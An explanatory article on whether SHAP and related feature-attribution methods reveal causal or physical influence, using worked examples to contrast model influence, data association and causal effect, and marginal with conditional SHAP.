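# Do feature attributions such as SHAP reveal causal or physical influence?

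## Three questions a feature score might answer

Feature attribution is a set of techniques for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. A model here is a fixed function that turns input variables, called features, into a prediction. Its internal parameters were set by training, which adjusts them until the predictions match past data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides the credit or blame for a single prediction. SHAP, the most widely used method, takes its formula from game theory. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) observes that researchers in neuroscience, physics, medicine, economics and the earth sciences now routinely treat such explanations as insight into the phenomenon the model was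 built to predict. Whether a score supports that interpretation depends on which question it answers.

### An invented example: the pump that runs hot

In one factory, wear inside the pump bearings causes both heat and pump failures, but no sensor records the wear. The factory trains a model to predict which pumps will fail within a year from bearing temperature, vibration and load. The model predicts well, and an attribution method gives temperature the highest score. The maintenance manager concludes that heat is destroying the pumps and orders cooling jackets. The jackets lower the temperature, but the pumps keep failing because the bearings are still worn.

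Suppose 200 of 1,000 pumps have worn bearings. Nine in ten worn pumps run hot, compared with one in ten sound ones. Half of the worn pumps and 5% of the sound ones fail within the year, regardless of temperature.

| | Hot | Cool |
|---|---|---|
| Worn | 180 pumps, 90 fail | 20 pumps, 10 fail |
| Sound | 80 pumps, 4 fail | 720 pumps, 36 fail |
| All | 260 pumps, 94 fail (36%) | 740 pumps, 46 fail (6%) |

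If, for simplicity, the model uses only temperature, its best predictions are 36% for a hot pump and 6% for a cool one. When an engineer replaces the temperature in a hot pump's record with a cool reading, the prediction falls by 30 percentage points. This is *model influence*, the change in a model's output when one of its inputs changes. It is a causal fact about the software, since nobody has touched the pump. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) stress this distinction in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using separate symbols for an object's true property and the number entered into the algorithm.

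The *association in the data* is the difference in failure rate between hot pumps (94 of 260 failed) and cool ones (46 of 740). It would exist even if nobody had trained a model. Here it equals the model influence, at 30 points, but the two can differ. Suppose every bearing had a second thermometer that always agreed with the first. A model could predict just as well from the first alone, in which case the second would have no influence on the output but would still have a 30-point association with failure. Variants of SHAP score such a feature differently. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice of variant depends on the application.

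A *causal effect* is the change in a real outcome when somebody sets a real variable to another value. If somebody cooled every pump in this fleet, 200 of them would still have worn bearings. Of those, 100 would fail, along with 40 sound pumps. The total would be 140 failures, the same as before, so the causal effect of temperature is zero.

The manager can't learn this from the factory's records, because nobody measures wear and he sees only the bottom row of the table. A second factory, in which heat itself wrecks the bearings, could produce the same bottom row. There, cooling every pump would cut the failures from 140 to about 62. The two factories could train identical models and compute identical scores, but the jackets would be wasted money in the first.

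### Observing and intervening

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, devised a notation for the difference. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where x happens to hold, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody makes x hold. In the first factory, P(failure | cool) is 6% and P(failure | do(cool)) is 14%.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, ranks questions on three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened had someone acted differently). Information from a lower level is not enough to answer a question on a higher one. A shop cannot predict what doubling a price would do from its sales records alone, however many it has, because customers may react in ways that past price rises never provoked.

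Two routes lead up from the first level. One is an experiment: fit cooling jackets to half the pumps at random and count failures. The other combines data with assumptions about what causes what. If the factory did record wear, and if wear were the only common cause of heat and failure, an analyst could use the adjustment formula

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z),

where z is the state of the bearing. For the pumps this gives 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.14, the correct answer, without anyone installing a jacket. The "if" carries the weight. Pearl points out that, for a three-variable diagram like this one, the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions, so the estimate is only as good as the knowledge behind them.

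Training a predictive model requires none of this. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, separates prediction tasks from causal tasks. In a prediction task, the output need only be close to the outcome in data resembling the training set, whereas the aim of a causal task is to learn what changing a feature would do. In the article's made-up subscription business, customers who report more bugs renew more often, because people who need the product do both. A finance department can use that pattern to forecast revenue, but it is not a reason for the head of engineering to add bugs.

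### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Causal analysts draw their assumptions as diagrams in which an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. Three small arrangements of arrows account for many of the ways in which association and causal effect differ.

A *confounder* is a variable that causes two others, as wear does in temperature ← wear → failure. The two effects move together even if neither acts on the other. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) describes a 1986 comparison of treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure on both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). Across all patients, however, the less invasive procedure had the higher success rate (82.6% against 78.0%). Doctors had tended to choose the less invasive procedure for smaller stones, which are easier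 to clear, so stone size influenced both the treatment and its success.

A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. For example, exercise lowers the risk of heart attack partly through its effect on cholesterol, so comparing only people with equal cholesterol hides part of the benefit of exercise. In the factory, wear might mediate the effect of load on failure. A model given a direct measurement of wear may then rely very little on load, even if overloading is the original cause of the failures.

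A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. Hospital admission is one example, since both heart disease and lung disease can cause it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how two independent diseases become negatively correlated among hospital patients, because a patient who lacks one of them must have been admitted for some other reason. Glymour gives an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when testing reached mainly severe cases and healthcare workers. In the test data, working in healthcare therefore appeared to protect people against severe disease.

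Analysts therefore need to adjust for a confounder, but adjusting for a mediator or a collider can introduce error. They often cannot determine from the data alone which of the three a variable is. Training a model for accuracy does not separate them either, because any of the three can improve its predictions.

### Reading a model and probing one

Some models need no separate explanation. If the pump model were a sum of three terms, one per feature, its coefficient for temperature would give the model influence exactly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, starts from the observation that a simple model is its own best explanation. A neural network with millions of parameters is too complex to serve as its own explanation, so an analyst computes a *post-hoc explanation* after training by probing the finished model and summarising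 how it responds.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. On her account, ProPublica mistook an association in the data for an influence on the model.

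Rudin also argues that a model doesn't have to be opaque to be accurate. A three-rule model using age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS does. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) see a trade-off between how easily people can understand a model and how complicated a pattern it can fit. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, while the physicists have in mind problems where the right function is unknown or very complex.

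A readable model would not have helped the factory, however, because its temperature coefficient would have been visible but just as misleading about the jackets. Rudin herself notes that "explanation" in this literature means an account of how a model works, not how the world works.

### The main methods, and why scientists took them up

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model that holds only near that input. SHAP adds features to a prediction one at a time and averages each one's contribution over all possible orders. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which moves in a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along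 the way. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and measures how much accuracy the model loses, so its score applies to the whole dataset rather than to a single prediction.

The early case for these tools was largely about trust. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the classifier needed to know about this model influence.

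Scientists also turned to attribution because complex models often predicted better than formulas they could read, and attribution seemed to offer some understanding without giving up that accuracy. Lundberg and Lee listed understanding of "the process being modeled" among the benefits of interpreting a model correctly. Gambhir and colleagues hold that feature importances can sometimes reveal new patterns in nature when the inputs have physical meaning. But *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) lists unjustified causal interpretation among the mistakes practitioners need to watch for.

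### What a physical claim adds

An engineer who says that heat destroys bearings usually means that P(failure | do(hot)) is high and has a *mechanism* in mind. Hot oil thins, the film between the metal surfaces breaks down, and the surfaces grind. She can also express the effect in *units* that someone else can check with another instrument, such as millimetres of wear per thousand hours at a given temperature. A SHAP score is in the units of the model's output. For example, temperature might add 12 percentage points to this pump's predicted risk relative to the average pump, and that number would change if the pump were compared with a different set of pumps.

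A physical claim should also *hold outside the training data*, or at least come with known limits. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of Newton's law of gravitation. A physicist can use its form alone to predict closed orbits, and to see that it should not be trusted as the distance between two bodies approaches zero. By contrast, Oh and Jin discuss neural networks that learned to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that label left and right, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. They lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

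Oh and Jin distinguish a model that predicts accurately, an explanation that describes the model faithfully, and a claim about how the phenomenon works. They imagine two models that both match nature on every possible input, but only one does so by reproducing nature's steps. No accuracy test could tell the models apart, and neither could SHAP, which uses only inputs and outputs and would give both the same scores. Oh and Jin want claims about mechanism to be supported by other evidence, such as independent theory or an intervention on the phenomenon itself.

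### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proof can establish what a score implies about a model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for a broad class of methods, a positive score does not in general mean that raising the feature raises the model's output. Such results apply to all models that meet their conditions, but they don't establish how a physical system, such as a pump, behaves.

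Researchers can use simulated data to test whether scores recover causal effects. They write the rules that generate the data, so they know each effect exactly, as with the table of pumps. How well the result applies to the systems scientists study depends on how closely the invented rules resemble those systems. Known physical equations make a stricter benchmark because experiments have already confirmed them and the researcher did not choose them to suit the test, but they are available only where the physics is already understood.

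An intervention comes closest to Pearl's do(x). In a simulated fluid flow, engineers can act on what an attribution method ranks highly and measure whether the flow responds. Success shows that the scores were useful for choosing where to act, but does not establish that they describe the mechanism correctly.

Agreement with expert opinion is weaker evidence than it appears. Gambhir and colleagues caution that if SHAP ranks the expected features first, this shows that the model is consistent with prior beliefs, not that it is correct. They recommend deciding in advance how to respond to a surprising score. Disputes in scientific and engineering journals show how researchers interpret the scores when they haven't decided this, and which inferences their colleagues reject.

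## What SHAP computes

SHAP is based on a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Each member receives the amount by which the earnings rise when they join, averaged over every order in which the team could have formed. SHAP treats the features as the members and the model's prediction as the earnings.

### Two features, step by step

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a toy model that computes a risk score from two symptoms, fever and cough. A patient with both symptoms scores 90, a patient with only a cough scores 10, and everyone else scores 0. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 25. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP divides the 65 points above that average between fever and cough.

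The calculation needs a *value function*, v(S), which gives the model's expected output when the analyst knows only the features in the set S. For this patient, v takes four values.

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Fever | 45 |
| Cough | 50 |
| Both | 90 |

If the analyst learns of the fever first, it adds 20 points and the cough then adds 45. If he learns of the cough first, it adds 25 and the fever then adds 40. SHAP averages each symptom's points over the two orders, which gives the fever 30 and the cough 35.

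For M features, the score of feature i is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, each of the two possible sets has a weight of one half, as in the example.

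### The properties and their limits

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the average output and the scores add up to the prediction, as in 25 + 30 + 35 = 90. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the case gets a score of zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features the analyst already knows, its score must not fall.

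An older method for decision trees, which reach their output through a series of splits, is not consistent because it uses only the order in which the tree splits on the features. Lundberg and colleagues compare the toy model with a simpler version that gives 80 for both symptoms and 0 otherwise. The simpler tree splits on fever first, and the older method gives the cough 40 points. A cough matters more in the toy model, so that tree splits on it first, and the older method gives it only 25 points. SHAP's score for the cough rises from 30 in the simpler model to 35 in the toy model.

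Lundberg and Lee also state a theorem that only the Shapley formula has all three properties. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* identifies an error in the theorem, since any weighted average over the orders has these properties, even one that uses only the fever-first order and so gives the fever 20 points and the cough 45. Equal weights follow only from a further condition, symmetry, which requires equal scores for features that make equal contributions. Equal weights don't suit every question. Doctors usually examine a painful arm before ordering an X-ray, when the examination can change their judgement a great deal. SHAP gives as much weight to the reverse order, in which the examination adds almost nothing, so it can understate what examinations contribute in practice.

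Neither the properties nor the formula involves the real outcome, so SHAP scores still add up when a model predicts badly. The properties also don't specify how to calculate v(S), and a model usually can't run with some of its inputs missing. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several ways to handle the missing inputs. Each produces its own Shapley values, and the results can differ so much that Sundararajan and Najmi consider the uniqueness theorem meaningless for explaining models.

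### The formula for a linear model

In *marginal SHAP*, the analyst fills in unknown features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known ones. This gives a simple result for a linear model,

f(x) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>M</sub>x<sub>M</sub>.

Averaging a linear model over an unknown feature puts the feature's mean, E[X<sub>j</sub>], in its place, so

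v(S) = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>j in S</sub> β<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>j not in S</sub> β<sub>j</sub>E[X<sub>j</sub>].

When feature i joins S, the term β<sub>i</sub>E[X<sub>i</sub>] becomes β<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> and all the other terms stay the same. The feature therefore adds the same amount in every order, and that amount is its score:

φ<sub>i</sub> = β<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − E[X<sub>i</sub>]).

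In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. The baseline for the scores is the average prediction, which *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives as β<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> β<sub>j</sub>E[X<sub>j</sub>]. Lundberg and Lee's original statement gives only β<sub>0</sub>, which is correct when every feature has a mean of zero.

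Suppose a linear model adds half a percentage point to a pump's predicted risk for each degree of temperature, and the average pump runs at 60 °C. SHAP then gives temperature a score of +10 points for a pump at 80 °C, zero for one at 60 °C and −5 for one at 50 °C. The model is equally sensitive to temperature in all three cases. A score of zero here means that the pump runs at the average temperature, not that temperature has no influence on the output.

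Scores for other kinds of model are harder to interpret. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x scores +2. Despite this positive score, raising x further would lower the output, because 2 is the maximum. The paper also considers a model that multiplies independent features with mean zero. For any given input, all the features get the same score, even if their values differ. If x<sub>1</sub> = 1 and x<sub>2</sub> = 10, the output is 10 and each feature scores 5.

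### Baselines and rankings

A score compares the case with a *baseline*, usually the average prediction over a sample of data. The first pump factory's one-feature model predicts a risk of 36% for a hot pump and 6% for a cool one, with a fleet average of 14%. A hot pump's temperature therefore scores 22 percentage points against the whole fleet and 30 against cool pumps alone. Kumar and colleagues note that the average may not correspond to any real case, and no pump in this fleet has a predicted risk of 14%.

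An analyst can also choose a single input as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take the model f = x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, each feature gets half the credit, because neither raises the output without the other. With (1, 0) as the baseline, x<sub>2</sub> gets all the credit, because x<sub>1</sub> already has its final value. Marginal SHAP amounts to averaging these scores over baselines drawn from the data.

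To rank features across a whole dataset, practitioners usually average the absolute values of the scores, because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel. In the pump fleet, temperature scores +22.2 points for each of the 260 hot pumps and −7.8 for each of the 740 cool ones, so the signed average is zero, while the absolute average is 11.5 points. The ranking therefore doesn't show direction, and it also depends on how much each feature varies. In a linear model, a feature's average absolute score is the size of its coefficient times its average distance from the mean. If the factory kept all its bearings within a degree of one another, temperature could fall to the bottom of the ranking with no change in its coefficient.

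### Calculating the scores in practice

The exact formula requires v(S) for every subset of features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for models of any kind, uses a sample of subsets of the features. For each subset, it keeps the case's own values for the features in the subset, fills in the others from rows of the training data, and averages the model's outputs. It then fits a linear regression that predicts these averages from which features each subset contains, giving the most weight to subsets with very few or nearly all of the features. The regression coefficients are the scores. If every subset were included, they would match the Shapley formula exactly.

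Lundberg and colleagues' *TreeSHAP* works only for models built from decision trees. It follows all the feature subsets down each tree at once, so it can explain a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. In its original mode, it follows both branches wherever a tree splits on an unknown feature and weights them by the number of training cases in each. A later mode computes marginal SHAP from a reference dataset.

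### Two ways to fill in unknown features

*Conditional SHAP* fills in the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones. If X<sub>rest</sub> stands for the features outside S, the two value functions are

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x<sub>S</sub>, X<sub>rest</sub>) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub> ].

The conditional and marginal formulas agree when the features are independent, but measurements of the same object rarely are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional formula. Because that formula is hard to calculate, they assumed the features were independent and approximated it with the marginal one. KernelSHAP therefore computed a different quantity from the one they had defined whenever features were correlated.

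Suppose a model is f = x<sub>1</sub>, which does not use x<sub>2</sub>. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The case to explain is x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> = 1.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 1 |
| x<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. In marginal SHAP, knowing x<sub>2</sub> makes no difference to the values filled in for x<sub>1</sub>, which still average 0. In conditional SHAP, an analyst who knows that x<sub>2</sub> = 1 expects x<sub>1</sub> to be 0.8. The scores follow from averaging over the two orders:

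marginal: φ<sub>1</sub> = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and φ<sub>2</sub> = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

conditional: φ<sub>1</sub> = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 and φ<sub>2</sub> = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4.

The 0.4 arises because a high x<sub>2</sub> tends to accompany a high x<sub>1</sub>, and therefore a high output. It is not a model influence, because changing x<sub>2</sub> alone leaves the output at 1. Conditional SHAP also credits the pump factory's second thermometer, which the model does not use, because it always agrees with the first. For a hot pump, conditional SHAP gives each thermometer 11 points, while marginal SHAP gives all 22 to the first.

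### The argument for marginal SHAP

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal formula is the right one, and that approximating the conditional formula more closely makes SHAP worse. They distinguish a real variable from the model input that records it. Normally the temperature of a bearing determines the number in the temperature field. But an analyst can type in a higher number and leave the vibration field unchanged, even if no real bearing could heat up without vibrating more. The model calculates its output only from the numbers it receives, so the relations between the real variables don't affect that calculation.

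In Pearl's notation, the effect of setting the inputs in S is

E[ f(X) | do(X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>) ] = E[ f(x<sub>S</sub>, X<sub>rest</sub>) ].

Setting some fields does not change the distribution of the others, so the right-hand side contains no conditioning and is the marginal value function. Deriving it requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that any model's inputs determine its output.

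This is why many authors call marginal SHAP "interventional". **The intervention changes only the model's inputs.** In the first pump factory, entering a cool reading for a hot pump lowers its predicted risk, but fitting a cooling jacket does not prevent failures. Janzing and colleagues state this limit themselves and note that the real outcome may even cause the features. For example, a model can predict a disease from its symptoms, but lowering a patient's fever won't cure the infection.

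Conditional SHAP can give non-zero scores to features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. Seven had coefficients of zero, yet conditional SHAP gave them non-zero scores. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does. Shapley's theory guarantees a score of zero to a member who never adds anything to the value function v, but a feature that the model ignores can still add to the conditional v. In the worked example, x<sub>2</sub> raises it from 0 to 0.8, even though x<sub>2</sub> does nothing in the model.

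Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion recordings, and the marginal scores had smaller errors. This result adds little to their argument, because they measured error against β<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − E[X<sub>i</sub>]), which is the exact marginal score for a linear model.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, objects that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation. In the worked example, when x<sub>1</sub> comes first, it gets 1 and x<sub>2</sub> gets 0, as if x<sub>1</sub> caused x<sub>2</sub>. When x<sub>2</sub> comes first, it gets 0.8 and x<sub>1</sub> gets 0.2, as if x<sub>2</sub> caused x<sub>1</sub>. Conditional SHAP averages these scores, although the two causal assumptions can't both be true and a confounder may make both false. The objection is sound against anyone who interprets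 the scores causally, but defenders of conditional SHAP don't have to do so.

### The argument for conditional SHAP

Marginal SHAP combines values from different cases, and some of the combinations could never occur. Rozenfeld, who favours marginal SHAP, gives the example of a model whose features include age and whether a person has a driving licence. Filling in one without regard to the other produces cases of children with licences. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Almost any value that marginal SHAP fills in for the third feature will break that rule. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be meaningless, but SHAP still uses those outputs to calculate the scores.

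In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) used data with known right answers to test how much this matters. Each case consisted of 20 noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five readings were centred on the opposite value. The trained model identified every outlier, and a correct explanation would give its five highest scores to those five readings. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the noise was lowest and for two thirds when it was highest. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. Marginal SHAP had mixed readings from 0-cases and 1-cases, which created new outliers during the calculation. The test favoured conditional SHAP in one respect, because the researchers had generated the data themselves and so knew the exact conditional distributions, which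 analysts of real data have to estimate.

Frye and colleagues also want explanations to match when two models give the same outputs on all real data. They trained a neural network on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further to suppress its dependence on the field for sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the people. Marginal SHAP gave sex a score of zero in the altered network, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks. The zero correctly describes the field's influence on the model, since editing the field no longer changes the output. But it would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether men and women still received different predictions, because the network could still use other fields that correlate with sex.

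In a third experiment, they predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each drug added on average. These averages matched the conditional SHAP scores of a single model trained on all ten. This fits their mathematical result that, for an ideal model, the conditional v(S) equals P(y | x<sub>S</sub>), the probability of the outcome given the known features. Conditional SHAP then measures how much each feature helps predict the outcome, which depends on associations in the data.

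### The cost of each choice

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. Marginal SHAP depends on how the model behaves where it has no training data. Conditional SHAP requires a distribution for every subset of features, so the analyst must also model how the features relate to one another, and errors in that model affect the scores. Adding a redundant copy of a feature also changes the scores, even if the model's predictions stay the same. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are not a suitable general measure of feature importance.

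The second model poses a serious practical difficulty. Estimating the conditional averages directly from the training data can fail completely with continuous measurements. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if each of a case's values occurs only once in the data, any single feature identifies the case, so every feature gets the same score regardless of how the predictive model uses it. TreeSHAP's original mode doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional, but Frye and colleagues found in the LSD experiment that its scores were closer to the marginal ones.

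Chen and colleagues reply that each version is useful for its own purpose. They trained a model on data from a lending website to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP score, then set each to its average value in turn, starting with the highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional one gave some of the credit to features with little or no influence on the model. This supports using marginal SHAP to decide which features to change to alter the model's output, but the experiment did not involve anyone's actual ability to repay a loan.

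Chen and colleagues prefer conditional SHAP for scientific discovery. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP spread the credit across each group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP's did. But marginal SHAP also recovered more of them than before when Chen and colleagues switched to a linear model that itself spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

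Only the 40 genes and random noise affected the simulated response, and all 40 genes were measured. A gene could therefore be associated with the response only through its own effect or through its correlation with one of the 40. In the pump factory, the cause is wear, which no sensor records, so conditional SHAP could only divide the credit among the sensor readings that wear affects.

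## How scores change with the features included

Both marginal and conditional SHAP explain a finished model, whose features have already been chosen. Adding or removing one feature can change the scores of the others, even if the system being modeled hasn't changed. A score therefore applies only to a model with a particular set of features.

The arithmetic is simplest in a linear model with *standardised* features, each of which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Marginal SHAP then gives a feature with a value of 1 a score equal to its coefficient. An analyst can compare that score with the causal effect of raising the real-world variable from 0 to 1.

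### An omitted cause

Suppose a city's electricity demand Y depends only on the outdoor temperature X<sub>2</sub>, with Y = 2X<sub>2</sub>. Ice-cream sales X<sub>1</sub> have a correlation of 0.8 with temperature but no effect on demand. A model given both features fits the data perfectly with f = 0·X<sub>1</sub> + 2X<sub>2</sub>. On a day when both features equal 1, temperature gets a score of 2 and ice-cream sales get a score of 0.

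Without temperature, the model uses ice cream as a proxy for it. When X<sub>1</sub> is 1, the best guess for X<sub>2</sub> is 0.8, so the best prediction of demand is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The model becomes f = 1.6X<sub>1</sub>, and ice cream scores 1.6, even though closing every ice-cream stall in the city would still save no electricity.

More generally, if Y = β<sub>1</sub>X<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>X<sub>2</sub> and the two features have correlation ρ, leaving out X<sub>2</sub> changes the coefficient of X<sub>1</sub> from β<sub>1</sub> to

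β<sub>1</sub> + ρβ<sub>2</sub>.

The added term can be large enough to reverse the sign. Dillon and colleagues simulated a subscription business in which sales staff gave bigger discounts to customers who needed the product less, and no feature recorded need. Discounts slightly raised the true chance of renewal, but the model learned a negative relationship, which appeared in the SHAP values. For illustration, a discount effect of 0.2, a need effect of 1 and a correlation of −0.6 between discount and need would give a score of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

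Including the real causes doesn't guarantee a correct score either. In the same simulation, advertising spend had no effect on renewal. Monthly usage and time since the last upgrade affected renewal and also determined advertising spend, and the model received both. Advertising spend still ranked among the top three features, because the training method favoured simple models and this one feature summarised two real causes.

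### A mediator

Suppose the amount of fertiliser, A, increases a harvest, Y, only by increasing the plants' leaf area, M. Leaf area equals 0.8A plus influences unrelated to fertiliser, and Y = 2M. Raising A by 1 raises M by 0.8 and Y by 1.6, so the causal effect of fertiliser on the harvest is 1.6.

A model with both fertiliser (A) and leaf area (M) is f = 0·A + 2M, and fertiliser scores 0. If the analyst leaves out leaf area, the model becomes f = 1.6A and fertiliser scores 1.6, its full effect. The zero is correct as a *direct effect*, because fertiliser doesn't change the harvest if leaf area stays fixed. But a farmer who concluded from the zero that fertiliser was useless and stopped applying it would harvest less.

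Fertiliser has the same scores as ice cream because the two datasets have the same statistical pattern. In each, the outcome is twice one feature, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the other feature. Fertiliser does affect the outcome, and leaving out leaf area reveals this, but leaving out temperature makes ice cream appear to have an effect when it has none. The analyst can tell these situations apart only by knowing what causes what.

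### Duplicates

Suppose an outcome rises by 2 for each unit of temperature, and the dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. After standardisation the two columns are identical. Every model of the form

f = aX<sub>1</sub> + (2 − a)X<sub>2</sub>

makes the same predictions on the data. At the value 1, the copies score a and 2 − a, which could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or even 5 and −3. The split depends on the training method.

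Real features are more often near-copies of each other than exact copies. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it matches the scores in the model, stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained, and complete if it always puts one feature above the other. When two features are interchangeable, one training run can produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run, with different random choices, a model that relies more on the second. A faithful and complete ranking must then reverse, so it can't be stable. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that changed on retraining.

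Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over 25 or more models, which gives interchangeable features equal scores. This makes the scores reproducible, but it doesn't show that both features have an effect. For example, two thermometers might always agree, though one controls a cooling fan and the other only feeds a display. Their averaged scores would tie in models that predict the fan's speed, even though only tampering with the first would change that speed.

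### A suppressor

Suppose one microphone picks up a speaker's voice S together with engine noise N, so X<sub>1</sub> = S + N. A second microphone beside the engine picks up only the noise, so X<sub>2</sub> = N. The outcome is the voice, Y = S. Voice and noise are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (Leaving X<sub>1</sub> unscaled keeps the coefficients whole.)

The best predictor is X<sub>1</sub> − X<sub>2</sub>, which recovers the voice exactly. When both microphones read 1, the first gets a score of +1 and the second −1. These scores add up to a prediction of 0, which is correct because all the sound came from the engine. The engine microphone is a *suppressor*. It is uncorrelated with the voice and could not predict it alone, but it cancels noise in the other microphone. Without it, the best model is ½X<sub>1</sub>, which explains half the variance in the voice.

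The score of −1 correctly describes the model, but it doesn't mean that engine noise makes people speak more quietly. The first microphone's reading is a collider, a common effect of voice and noise, so voice and noise become associated once the model takes that reading into account. Conditional SHAP has the same problem, since it would give the engine microphone a score of −0.25.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives such scores for a similar two-feature problem and shows that LIME, permutation importance and integrated gradients also give the suppressor a non-zero score. Keeping only the top-ranked features can still leave the suppressor in. If the first microphone picked up the noise at three times the strength, the best predictor would be X<sub>1</sub> − 3X<sub>2</sub>, and the suppressor would have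 the larger coefficient. The paper proposes that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. SHAP fails that standard, but the standard does not test whether a feature influences the model.

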